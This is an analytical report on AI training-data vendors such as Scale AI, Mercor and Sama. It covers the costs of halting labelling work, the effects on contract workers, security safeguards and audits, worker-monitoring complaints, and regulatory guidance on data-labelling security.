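The availability of other vendors must have mattered too. When Google wanted to leave Scale, several vendors were eager for its business. The chief executive of Handshake told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Turing called neutrality "essential". Both were selling a competing service, but their eagerness shows that Google had alternatives. OpenAI's position with Mercor was probably harder. By 2025 it was relying more on newer vendors such as Mercor, according to a source cited by Metz, partly because Scale could not supply the expertise it needed. Leaving Mercor a year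 later would have meant giving up one of its replacements for Scale.

Meta could send work to Scale instead. By June 2026 it was also assigning its own engineers to label data, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). The engineers belonged to a unit of 6,500 people, and many of them resented the work. Stan does not link these assignments to the pause, and Meta may have had other reasons for them. A year earlier, Brendan Foody of Mercor had told Reuters that many AI developers wanted to hire their own labellers to keep their data secure.

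Publicity is a weaker explanation for the pause. Social Media Today suggested that Meta wanted to distance itself from Mercor to avoid a backlash, but it offered no evidence from inside the company. If Meta had wanted credit for acting quickly, it would presumably have announced the pause, but the news came from unnamed sources and Meta confirmed it weeks later. Meta might still have acted partly to avoid bad publicity if it feared that a second leak would look worse than the first.

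Meta also had a financial reason to prefer Scale, a Mercor competitor that was suing Mercor over trade secrets at the time. As the owner of 49% of Scale, Meta would benefit from any profit Scale made on work that had previously gone to Mercor. A pause would therefore have cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI or Anthropic, neither of which is known to own a large share of a competing vendor. But the stake cannot be the whole reason for Meta's pause, because Meta had held it for more than nine months before the breach and had kept buying from Mercor throughout. The stake may help explain why Meta has been in no hurry to return.

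## What does halting data work cost, and who pays?

An AI developer that halts work with a vendor mainly loses time. It doesn't pay for data it isn't receiving, but it has to train new people and may miss the date of a training run. Data workers lose income immediately. The vendor's losses depend on how many other clients want its workers. In spring 2026, Meta stopped work with both Mercor and Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. Mercor's sales had doubled by July, while Sama is now liquidating.

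### What the client loses

A half-finished dataset may be much less than half as useful. Suppose a vendor is halfway through reviewing 8,000 medical tasks when the client halts the project. The client can't safely train on the 4,000 unreviewed tasks until someone checks them. The approved tasks may also leave out whole specialties, such as psychiatry if the vendor was saving it for last.

The client also loses trained raters. A physician who has spent a month on the warfarin project has learned how the client wants unusual cases handled, by asking questions in the chat channel and having work sent back. Much of this never gets into the guidelines, so new physicians repeat the same mistakes. Some of the original physicians may return through another vendor, since specialists can sign up with several, but the client can't count on it.

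Marking standards can shift between the old batch and the new one. In the warfarin example, the rubric gave 7 points for noticing the antibiotic, and answer B won by 15 points to 12. If the new vendor's physicians allot only 4 points for this, the two answers tie at 12, and training on the new batch would no longer favour the answer that noticed the antibiotic. The client can check for such shifts by having the new team re-mark a few hundred old tasks, but it has to pay for that work and wait for the results.

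The data also has to arrive in time for training. Developers share their chips among many teams, and a team that isn't ready when its turn comes can either train on the data it has or let another team go first. A three-week delay in the data may therefore delay the model by more than three weeks if the team gives up its turn, or not at all if it trains without the missing data.

No AI developer seems to have publicly blamed a late model on a halt in data work. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, five months after it reportedly planned to leave Scale AI, and Meta has not said that its pause with Mercor delayed anything. Outsiders could easily miss the effects of a halt, because developers seldom announce release dates far in advance and can launch on time with a weaker model.

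### A worked example

Suppose a client halts a project that yields 2,000 accepted tasks a week. A replacement vendor delivers nothing for two weeks while it recruits and trains people, then 25%, 50% and 75% of normal output over the next three weeks, and full output after that. The table compares this with a project where a second vendor was already supplying 30% of the tasks and keeps supplying them after the halt.

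| Week after the halt | Delivered, one vendor | Shortfall | Delivered, second vendor in place | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 0 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |
| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 950 | 1,050 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 700 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,650 | 350 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Total | 5,000 | 7,000 | 7,100 | 4,900 |

With one vendor, the client ends up 7,000 tasks behind, or 3.5 weeks of work, compared with 4,900 tasks, or about 2.5 weeks, if a second vendor is in place. The gap remains after the sixth week unless someone works faster than normal. A replacement vendor doing an extra 500 tasks a week would need 14 weeks to make up 7,000.

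Suppose the client had ordered 20,000 tasks for a training run ten weeks away, and halted the work after four weeks. With one vendor, it would have 13,000 tasks when the run started. Training on those might work nearly as well as training on all 20,000, since one or two thousand tasks were enough to improve the models in the Corecraft and Mercor experiments. It would work less well if the missing 7,000 covered a subject the other tasks didn't.

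A second vendor helps less than the table suggests, because it can have a breach too. Suppose each vendor has a 3% annual chance of an incident that makes the client halt work. With one vendor, the expected shortfall is 3% of 7,000, or 210 tasks a year. With two, halts are smaller but more frequent, and the expected shortfall is still 210 tasks (3% of 4,900 plus 3% of 2,100, the shortfall if the smaller vendor stops).

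The second vendor reduces the expected shortfall only if it can expand in an emergency. If either vendor could immediately raise its output by half, the client would lose 3,400 tasks when the larger one stopped and none when the smaller one stopped. The expected shortfall would then be 102 tasks a year.

But the client also has to show its guidelines to one more company. If the same incidents also leak the guidelines, the chance of a leak rises from 3% to 5.9% a year. If a leak would cost the client $5 million, the extra risk adds an expected cost of about $146,000 a year. The second vendor saves an average of 108 tasks a year, or about a twentieth of a week's work, so using one is worth the risk only if a week's delay costs more than about $2.7 million.

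It probably doesn't for a small medical dataset, but it easily could for a developer's main model. Meta forecast capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026, according to The Next Web, which is more than $2 billion a week. All these probabilities are invented, and a client may want a second vendor for other reasons, such as better prices. Relying on one vendor also doesn't avoid the exposure altogether, because a client that has to find a replacement after a breach will show its guidelines to another company anyway, with less time to check that company's security.

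### Scale AI's losses

Scale AI cut about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, in July 2025, a month after the Meta deal. It also stopped working with about 500 contractors. Jason Droege, the interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly, and mentioned changes in demand. The departing clients probably made the problem worse. The $200 million that Google had planned to spend with Scale in 2025 equalled 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

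Scale is a private company and does not seem to have published accounts showing how much business it lost. Further job cuts reported in December 2026 suggest that its work for leading AI developers has not fully recovered.

Scale's owners did much better than its staff. Meta's investment valued the company at about $29 billion, and Scale said it would distribute the proceeds to shareholders, including employees with vested shares. The deal drove clients away, and the people who lost their jobs had not made it.

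Competitors gained much of the work. Mercor benefited indirectly from the Meta deal, according to HotNews.ro's *O firmă fondată de 3 studenți care au renunțat la facultate*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Investors valued Mercor at $2 billion in February 2025 and $10 billion that October.

### Mercor's recovery

Mercor grew faster after its breach than before it. Foody, its chief executive, said in July 2026 that annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by 12) had reached $2 billion, up from $1 billion four months earlier, according to Outlook Business. By November it was $3 billion, with $250 million of sales in the latest month, according to NDTV.

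Mercor passes most of this money on to contractors, who receive 60–70% of what clients pay, according to Outlook Business. The table applies that share to every date, although the share may have changed. The September 2025 figure comes from The Next Web.

| Date | Annualised revenue | Contractors' share | Left for Mercor |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $500 million | $300–350 million | $150–200 million |
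| March 2026 (breach) | $1 billion | $600–700 million | $300–400 million |
| July 2026 | $2 billion | $1.2–1.4 billion | $600–800 million |
| November 2026 | $3 billion | $1.8–2.1 billion | $0.9–1.2 billion |

On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA (2026). That is twice its valuation before the breach. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, wrote that Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach, but these figures don't show the effect of that loss.

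The recovery is decent evidence that Mercor's clients as a group either needed the company or weren't frightened enough to leave, but it doesn't show which. A developer that depends on Mercor would keep buying, and so would one that had learned from the investigators' findings that the thieves took nothing important.

The totals also don't show that the leading AI developers increased their spending. Foody said that Mercor's customer base had more than doubled in a year to over 100, and that growth had sped up over the previous six months as other businesses began to test and train their own models. Spending by those businesses may have replaced revenue from Meta or from developers that quietly cut back. Comparing each developer's monthly spending before and after the breach would show whether it rose, but neither Mercor nor its clients publish those figures.

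The valuation also doesn't show how good Mercor's security is, because investors were paying high prices for AI companies in general. Start-ups built on AI raised $102 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 64% of the world's venture capital, according to Crunchbase figures cited by CNA. Investors also care about future profits, which a leak of someone else's secrets may not reduce by much.

### Lost work at Mercor

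Data workers on Meta's projects at Mercor lost paid hours when the pause began, and nobody told them why, according to Wired. Mercor may have had little choice, because a vendor can't easily tell workers that Meta has suspended a project if the project's codename is supposed to hide the client. But workers who don't know the reason can't judge whether to wait or look for another job.

Futurism, citing New York Magazine, reports that Mercor's contracts often end without warning. In an earlier dispute, contractors accused Mercor of firing them and then offering them work on another project at a much lower hourly rate. Three class actions filed before the hack challenged the company's reliance on independent contractors. In the United States, independent contractors usually can't claim the unemployment benefits that laid-off employees generally can.

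The one-vendor example roughly shows how the losses divide. Suppose each task takes four hours of paid work at $80 an hour, and workers receive 65% of what the client pays. Over the five weeks, the first vendor's workers lose 40,000 hours of work and $3.2 million in pay. The vendor loses about $1.7 million, out of which it would have paid its own staff and other costs. The replacement vendor's workers earn just under $1 million. The client spends about $3.4 million less than it would have and gets 7,000 fewer tasks.

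The client may still lose more than the workers if a model is late. But the workers lose wages they may have needed for rent, and they had no part in deciding to install LiteLLM or pause the project. Those who find other work quickly lose less, and Mercor's growth must have helped some of them. No public count exists of how many people lost hours or how many of them Mercor moved to other projects.

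### Meta and Sama

The halt at Sama in Kenya hurt workers more severely, and it followed workers' disclosures rather than a hack. Meta paused the work in March 2026 after Sama's workers told two Swedish newspapers about the intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. The pause was to last while Meta looked into their claims, according to a BBC report carried in MyJoyOnline's *Meta in row after workers who say they saw smart glasses users*.

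Sama tried and failed to keep its Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* (2026). On 16 April it issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta programme. The Oversight Lab, a campaign group, said the workers had six days' notice, according to LiFO's *Εταιρεία στην Κένυα που συνεργάζεται με τη Meta απολύει πάνω από 1.000*, which relays the Guardian's reporting. Sama says it followed Kenya's redundancy law and offered counselling and other support.

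Sama disputes Meta's claim that it fell short of Meta's standards. It told the BBC, "At no point were we notified of any failure to meet those standards". Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement believes Meta meant "standards of secrecy".

Meta has not said which standard Sama failed to meet, but it says it paused the work because of the claims in the newspapers, so the workers' disclosures did start the process. Meta's and Wambalo's explanations may be compatible. If workers broke confidentiality by speaking to journalists, Meta could regard that as a failure by Sama, while Wambalo would regard Meta's decision as punishment for speaking out.

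The jobs were valuable to the people who held them. *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit* (Vota, 2026) describes a randomised study of 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who received training and a referral for a job at Sama later had monthly earnings 37% above the comparison group's, and fewer of them were unemployed, by a margin of 10 percentage points. Those who received only the training were no better off after two and a half years. The gains therefore seem to have come from the job, which depended on the client.

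People in the study who had left Sama still earned more than the comparison group, which suggests that the experience helped them elsewhere. But those who leave voluntarily may be the ones with good offers, and these workers left one at a time. Vota points out that nobody has measured what happens when 1,108 people with similar skills start looking for work in the same city in the same month.

Pay at Sama's delivery centre was about $301 a month with benefits, according to the study. At that rate, 1,108 people would lose a total of roughly $334,000 a month, about what Mercor was paying its contractors every two hours in July 2026. As employees, Sama's workers had some protection that Mercor's contractors lacked. Kenyan law requires severance of at least 15 days' pay for each full year of service, plus a month's notice or a month's pay instead. Someone who had worked there for 25 months, the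 average in 2020, would receive about two months' pay, or $600.

TIME (2026) reported on 9 November that Sama is liquidating and cites lawsuits as the reason. Former content moderators have been suing Sama and Meta in Kenya for years, and HapaKenya's *Meta ends Sama contract in Kenya amid legal turmoil & privacy scandals* (2026) reports that their claims total more than $1.6 billion. Losing the Meta contract must also have left Sama with less money to defend itself. If the moderators win, they may struggle to collect anything from a company that no longer exists, though Meta could still pay.

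### Dependence on a few vendors and clients

Meta left Mercor and Sama within weeks of each other, and the outcomes differed mostly because of how many other clients each company had. Mercor says it has over 100 customers and more demand than it can meet, so when one client leaves, it can offer the same lawyers and physicians to another. Sama had worked for Meta since 2017, and Vota reports that about 1,500 Sama staff were on the original contract. Sama had no comparable client to replace Meta.

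Depending on one client can also affect how a vendor treats its workers. In 2019, Daniel Motaung tried to unionise Sama's Facebook moderators. His dismissal letter said his actions had put the company's relationship with Facebook at great risk, according to a TIME report that Vota cites. Sama says it fired him for bullying and coercing colleagues.

Clients depend on vendors too, especially for experts. At least half a dozen large vendors sell training data, but few of them can supply several hundred suitable specialists within weeks. If one in ten of the cardiologists a new vendor approaches applies, and half of the applicants pass its tests, it has to approach 2,000 to find 100. An established vendor already has many cardiologists registered and knows from past projects which ones do careful work. It can also offer them another project when one ends, so they have less reason to leave.

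This advantage grows with the number of clients, so small vendors struggle to catch up. Mercor coordinated 30,000 contractors by October 2025, according to HotNews.ro, and had only about 400 permanent staff the following July. Large vendors can also buy smaller ones. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, an AI-training start-up in which Foody had personally invested, according to Dina.

Vendors can overcome the barriers, since Mercor was founded only in 2023 and Handshake grew quickly when clients left its competitors. But a client that needs rubrics next week can't wait a year for a new vendor to be ready. A client's threat to leave is therefore weakest when it needs the data urgently, and a vendor with other customers waiting may not take the threat very seriously.

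Meta was better placed than most to carry out its threat. In 2025, its new AI laboratory was already buying data from Surge AI and Mercor as well as Scale, according to five people cited in Villpress' *Cracks are forming in Meta’s partnership with Scale AI*. Meta therefore didn't have to find a replacement from scratch when it paused work with Mercor. But its use of other vendors after investing in Scale suggests that no single vendor could easily supply everything it wanted. Its own engineers weren't a simple substitute either, since in June 2026 Meta had to let them opt out of making training data, according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026).

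Leaving a vendor would be much harder if several developers did it at once. Suppose three clients each need 2,000 tasks a week, and the remaining vendors can spare only 2,000 between them. An even split would give each client about 670, though clients willing to pay more would get more. Experts who had lost work at the first vendor would soon apply to the others, but those vendors would need weeks to vet them, and all three clients would be waiting for the same people.

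## Which safeguards reduce the risk, and at what price?

Some of the cheapest safeguards are the most useful. Restricting shared files to named accounts would have prevented the leaks from Scale AI's and Surge AI's open documents, and pinning software versions would probably have kept the LiteLLM malware off Mercor's machines. Moving the work onto the client's own systems costs more but leaves less data at the vendor to steal. Security certificates and worker monitoring are less dependable, because a certificate may not cover the system that fails, and monitoring creates recordings and face scans that hackers can steal.

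### Controlling access to the work

The table matches the main technical controls with known failures.

| Safeguard | What it would have prevented or limited | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts on shared files | The open files at Scale AI and Surge AI | Copying by people who have permission |
| Labelling on the client's systems | Theft of clients' tasks from Mercor | Chat messages and workers' screenshots |
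| Locked-down remote desktops | Screenshots of iRobot's images | Photographs of the screen |
| Splitting a project | Manuals that describe both a model's faults and the remedy | Workers who sign up with several vendors |
| Short-lived credentials | Theft of LiteLLM's publishing secrets | Malware that stays and collects new credentials |
| Pinned software versions | Automatic installation of the malicious LiteLLM | Flaws in the pinned version |
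| Early deletion | Exposure of Google's old Bard manuals | Theft of current work |
| Signed records | No known case, but they would reveal altered labels | False answers from the original worker |

A vendor can tie file permissions to its list of active workers instead of adding and removing people by hand. When a physician joins the warfarin project, the software gives their account access to the guidelines, and it withdraws that access when they leave. The vendor has to pay for the accounts and keep the list accurate.

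When workers label data inside the client's own systems, the vendor supplies the people but doesn't store the tasks. Mercor says this limited what its intruder could take from many customers. But it protects only what stays in those systems. Workers still ask about the guidelines on Slack, and vendors write their own instructions, such as the list of websites that Anthropic said it had never seen.

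Suppose a client employs five engineers at $400,000 a year each to run its labelling tool. That $2 million is four times the typical contract Lambert describes, but only 1% of the $200 million that Google planned to spend with Scale in 2025. Large developers can therefore afford to run their own tool much more easily than small ones. The client also becomes responsible for thousands of outsiders' accounts, and an attacker may steal the password to one of them.

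A locked-down remote desktop goes further by showing the worker a picture of a computer that runs in the client's data centre. The client can block downloads, printing, and copying and pasting, and some products also block screenshots. These restrictions also make it less convenient to answer tasks with a chatbot, although a worker can still retype its answer from another screen. A worker can also photograph the task with a phone, so some clients may want to display a faint worker number across the screen to help trace a leaked photograph.

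The desktops are fairly cheap. A physician who works 20 hours a week at $110 an hour earns about $9,500 a month, so a desktop at an assumed $40 a month adds 0.4% to the cost of labour. Delays could cost much more. If a slow desktop adds one minute to each 15-minute comparison, the client pays about $640 a month extra for the same work.

### Splitting a project

A client can also divide a project so that no vendor sees all of it. In the warfarin example, physicians at one vendor could write the patients' messages, those at a second could write the criteria, and those at a third could mark the answers without seeing the points.

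This works best for information that is valuable only in combination. A list of a model's faults, for example, is less useful to a rival without the instructions for fixing them. Finished examples are harder to protect this way, because a rival can train on just a third of them. Hiding how many points each criterion in a rubric is worth may also achieve little, since Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked about as well without labels showing which criteria mattered most.

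Suppose each vendor has a 3% annual chance of a leak, and leaking the whole project would cost the client $5 million. With one vendor, the expected loss is $150,000 a year. Splitting the project among three vendors raises the chance of at least one leak to 8.7%, and lowers the expected loss only if leaking one part would cost less than about $1.7 million. The client also has to coordinate three companies, and physicians who see only part of a task may misunderstand it.

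### Credentials and software

Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM, and they would also help vendors, whose cloud storage keys could, for example, expire after an hour. But malware that remains on a machine can collect each new key, so the vendor still has to find and remove it. The main drawback of short-lived credentials is the engineering time they require, and a failed renewal occasionally causes an outage.

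Pinning is safer when the pin includes the file's fingerprint, because the system then rejects a file whose contents have changed. TechInformed reports that the attackers hijacked Trivy's version tags, the labels other systems use to request a particular release, so a system that pinned a version only by its label could have received malicious code.

Pinned software also misses security fixes until someone updates it. One compromise is to install new releases automatically once they have been public for a day. PyPI removed the malicious LiteLLM versions on the day they appeared, so this delay would have avoided them. The delay would also hold back urgent fixes for a day unless someone approved an exception.

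Companies can also install fewer outside packages. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including a library for using the French company Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects to Mistral's service with its own code instead of that library. The drawback is that LiteLLM's engineers have to maintain this code themselves.

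### Early deletion and signed records

A vendor that delivers 2,000 tasks a week and keeps each one for a year holds 104,000 tasks. If it deletes each batch after four weeks, it holds 8,000, so a thief can take 92% fewer. Mercor would also have limited the harm to its contractors by deleting their interview videos soon after deciding whom to hire.

Deleting data too early makes it harder to settle a dispute over pay or investigate suspicious labels. The client can reduce these problems by keeping the delivered data and having the vendor keep only a short record of who produced each item.

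Signed records make that history trustworthy. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. For the warfarin task, the record might show that physician 418 preferred answer B at 14:02, reviewer 77 approved this at 16:30, and an engineer changed the label to A at 03:15. Each signed entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone changes or deletes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches.

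An intruder with the signing key could forge new entries, so the vendor should keep the key on a separate system and regularly send the client the latest fingerprint. Storage costs almost nothing, since a million entries of one kilobyte each fit in a gigabyte. Getting every labelling tool and engineer to use the system is harder. Signed records also can't show that physician 418 was at the keyboard or answered honestly.

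### Contracts

Contracts cover some risks that technical controls can't. A client can require the vendor to report a suspected breach within a day, name every company that supplies its workers, and get permission before adding another. It can bar managers on its projects from working for a competing developer for six months. It can reserve the right to end the contract and have its files deleted if a competitor buys a stake in the vendor, as Meta did with Scale.

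The vendor will charge for some of these promises, such as not moving managers to another client's project, because those managers may sit idle. Compensation may be far smaller than the loss. If a $500,000 contract limits the vendor's liability to the fees paid, a client that loses $5 million can recover at most a tenth of it. Promises about what a manager says to a new employer are also hard to enforce.

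### Security certificates

Large customers often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on a company's security measures and procedures. A Type 1 report covers their design at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an independent auditor found that the company meets an international standard for managing information security.

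LiteLLM advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch, cited by TechInformed, reported that the start-up Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification work. Days before the LiteLLM attack, an anonymous customer accused Delve of falsifying such work. *Delve* (deepdelver, 2026) alleges that the start-up's platform supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, evidence of tests that nobody had run, and auditors' conclusions written before any independent review.

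The accusations followed a leak of Delve customers' audit reports through a Google spreadsheet that, like the files at Scale, was open to the public. deepdelver describes paying $6,000 for a package that included SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a penetration test (a simulated attack), after Delve had first asked $15,000 for SOC 2 alone. Such a low price would leave little money for an accountant to examine a company thoroughly, though it doesn't prove that the examination was inadequate.

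Delve denies producing fake reports. It says that licensed, independent auditors issue the final opinions and that customers can choose their own auditors. It has offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the start-up accelerator Y Combinator has dropped the company. Mercor says it was not a Delve customer. LiteLLM is seeking new certificates through another compliance company, Vanta, and independent auditors.

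Even an honest audit may have missed the weaknesses that let the attackers into LiteLLM. The audited company's management chooses the system, the period and the categories that a SOC 2 report covers, according to a KPMG guide. The security category is compulsory, but confidentiality is optional. A vendor could therefore get a favourable report that covers its payments platform but not the shared folder where it keeps clients' guidelines.

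Companies can also leave their own suppliers out of a SOC 2 report. Most reports do this, according to the audit firm Sensiba's *SOC 2 Scope*, even when the company's system depends on those suppliers. A labelling vendor's report might then exclude both its cloud provider and another company that recruits some of its workers. In a broader type of examination, which covers a whole organisation's cybersecurity, management remains responsible for all the controls, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

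Auditors also typically test only samples. Suppose a vendor requires a second engineer to approve every software change, but 5% of changes skip this step. An auditor who checks 25 changes at random has a 28% chance of finding no violation. The audit report also covers a past period, so the vendor may have installed new software since. And confirming that the vendor has a procedure for reviewing labels doesn't establish that the labels are right.

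A SOC 2 report is still useful to a client that reads it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to check what the report covers, when the testing took place, who did it, and whether the findings are plausible. A client with a valuable project could also pay for a test of the systems its work will use, which costs more than accepting an existing certificate but gives more relevant results.

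### Identity checks and monitoring

Identity checks mainly defend against rented and duplicate accounts. A single check at registration does little to stop renting. Repeated face checks at unpredictable times are more effective because the account owner has to be available for every check. But they are more intrusive, and each one produces biometric data that someone has to store or delete.

False alarms add up across checks. If each check wrongly rejects an honest worker 1% of the time, eight independent checks give that worker about an 8% chance of at least one rejection. Someone should be able to review a rejection quickly, because the worker may lose income while waiting.

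Monitoring software can show that a worker pasted in an answer or copied a client's document. In the Texas lawsuit against Mercor, workers allege that the company watched their screens with a program called Insightful, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Screen recordings could help a vendor investigate a leak, but they may contain the client's tasks and the worker's private messages.

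The software's maker may share some of the data too. Researchers at Northeastern University and other institutions examined nine workplace monitoring platforms, including Hubstaff and Time Doctor 2, and found that they shared workers' personal data with outside companies, often without clearly disclosing it. Insightful was not among the nine, so the study doesn't show what happened to Mercor's recordings.

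Stolen faces and voices can help criminals impersonate people. The head of a company that sells deepfake detection warned of this after the Mercor breach, according to Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*. A vendor could reduce this danger by erasing the video of each identity check and keeping only the result and date, but would then have less evidence if a worker disputed the result.

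### The complaints against Scale AI

In October 2026, a French report on Scale AI's platform Outlier and a set of legal complaints about the platform became public within two weeks of each other. The academic group DiPLab and the technical group Reversing.Works published the report on 15 October, based on network traffic that 35 workers in 12 European countries had shared from their computers. La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA* describes how software called FullStory recorded workers' clicks and mouse movements in enough detail to reconstruct a session almost like a video.

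The company Persona had checked one worker's identity seven or eight times in two years, and the worker said nobody had explained how it used the data. Scale did not answer La Nación's questions. The workers in the study may not be typical of Outlier's more than 900,000 registered contributors, but network traffic is stronger evidence of what the platform collects than workers' memories are.

On 27 October, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data protection regulators, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers followed workers on Outlier and recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Noyb also argues that the repeated face checks break European rules on biometric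 data. Four workers had asked Outlier for copies of their data and, according to the complaints, received no answer. Noyb wants regulators to investigate and fine Scale.

Some of the trackers came from Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn, according to The Standard's *Data rights group takes aim at AI platform Scale*. The *outlier.ai* page from Ghostery, a tracker-blocking company, also lists Facebook and TikTok trackers on the site. These findings include Outlier's public pages, so they don't show that every tracker runs during work. But advertising trackers do nothing obvious to prevent fraud, and Scale could remove them without weakening its identity checks.

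Scale rejected the claims the next day as "unfounded and inaccurate". It said workers had received notice of its practices and consented to them, and that it used standard tools to verify identities, prevent fraud and protect confidential projects, according to The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. It also said it doesn't sell workers' personal data or use it to train customers' models. Consent may be a weak defence in Europe, where regulators often doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer's request. Scale regards its contributors as independent contractors, but they may also have to accept monitoring to get paid.

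Scale says some projects use a separate screen-recording tool that workers choose to turn on. Centrum.cz's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026) reports that Outlier's August 2026 terms describe about one screenshot a minute and state that the images may include private messages. At that rate, 1,000 people each working 20 hours a week would generate about 1.2 million screenshots a week, many of them showing a client's unpublished work.

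The regulators have not announced a decision. They will have to judge whether less intrusive checks would work nearly as well. AlgorithmWatch's investigation shows that account fraud occurs, but there are no public figures on how much of it Outlier's monitoring prevents.

### In-house teams and AI feedback

A developer can avoid vendors by hiring its own data workers. It can then control their computers and investigate problems directly, and it does not share a vendor's managers with competitors. But employees can still make mistakes, leak documents or leave for a competitor.

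Hiring is also expensive when the developer needs specialists only briefly. Two hundred chemists working 40 hours a week for six weeks at $100 an hour earn $4.8 million. If workers receive 65% of what the client pays, a vendor charges about $7.4 million. Employing the same chemists for a year at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $50 million. An in-house team makes more sense for skills the developer needs all year, or for a small amount of sensitive work such as writing private test questions.

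AI models can replace some human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., Anthropic, 2022) describes one method. A model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. A model then uses written principles to compare pairs of new answers, which produces preference data without people labelling each pair for harm. The researchers still relied on people to judge helpfulness.

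AI feedback can work about as well as human feedback on some tasks. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one summarising model with each. People compared each model's summaries with those of a supervised fine-tuning baseline, and preferred the AI-feedback model's 71% of the time and the human-feedback model's 73% of the time. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

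AI judges can share the main model's mistakes, and specialist advice is harder to judge than summaries. A developer can have specialists check a sample, but it may again need a vendor to find them. If the judge is another company's model, the developer also sends its unreleased model's answers to that company, which may be a competitor, unless it runs the judge on its own computers.

### Meta's recordings of its employees

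Developers can also learn how people do office work by recording their own staff. In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, which recorded employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents to train AI agents on how people carry out everyday tasks. Employees protested and circulated a petition, and the recordings raised concerns under European privacy law, according to the OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026).

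Meta paused the programme in June after discovering that any employee could access the recordings. These included full AI prompts, transcriptions, performance data and private conversations, according to *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026). Meta said it had designed the programme with privacy safeguards and had so far found no sign that employees had improperly accessed the data.

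This was a smaller exposure than a public leak, since outsiders apparently couldn't open the files. But a large company has thousands of employees who have no reason to see a colleague's performance review or an unreleased project. Moving data collection in-house removed the vendor but didn't fix the permissions, which had also failed at Scale and Surge. Recording fewer people, filtering out private material and deleting the originals quickly would reduce the risk, although filtering takes work and could remove useful examples.

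### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations track where data came from, use digital fingerprints to detect changes, sign revisions digitally, encrypt data, control access, delete data securely and assess risks regularly. It also advises buyers to check datasets before using them and to consider asking suppliers to certify that the data contains no known malicious material.

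The guidance is voluntary, and its discussion of the data supply chain is mostly about large datasets gathered from the web. Its advice on signatures and deletion applies well to labelling vendors, but the guidance is much less useful on contract workers who read confidential guidelines or vendors that serve competing developers.

China's rules deal more directly with labelling. In a 2024 technical document, its cybersecurity standards committee told providers of generative AI to train and assess labellers, separate labelling from reviewing, and have a reviewer approve every safety-related label. A national standard on the security of data labelling took effect in November 2025. Separating the jobs makes it harder for one dishonest worker to approve their own false labels, but it doesn't help if a labeller and a reviewer collude.

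The European Union's AI Act addresses labelling mainly in systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Providers of these systems must manage how they collect and label data, and protect the systems against data poisoning where appropriate. The Act also requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. The code of practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, focuses on protecting unreleased model weights.

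The UK government has been consulting on whether to regulate workplace monitoring further, according to Baker McKenzie's *EMEA HR Privacy and Workplace AI Newsletter July 2026* (2026). Stricter limits could force vendors to find less intrusive ways to detect fraud.

### Developers' own frameworks

Leading developers' published safety frameworks mostly concern model weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, aims to make weights harder to steal. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets security levels to prevent theft of weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 includes supply-chain security among its possible controls but sets no specific rules for labelling vendors. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased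 weights but has no equivalent requirement for training methods.

Frameworks about catastrophic harm reasonably put protecting weights first, because someone who steals them gets a working model and can try to remove its safeguards. A thief with only a medical rubric would still have to train a model. But protections for weights don't necessarily protect training methods. For example, Anthropic limits how quickly data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which works because the files are enormous, whereas a rubric is small enough to email.

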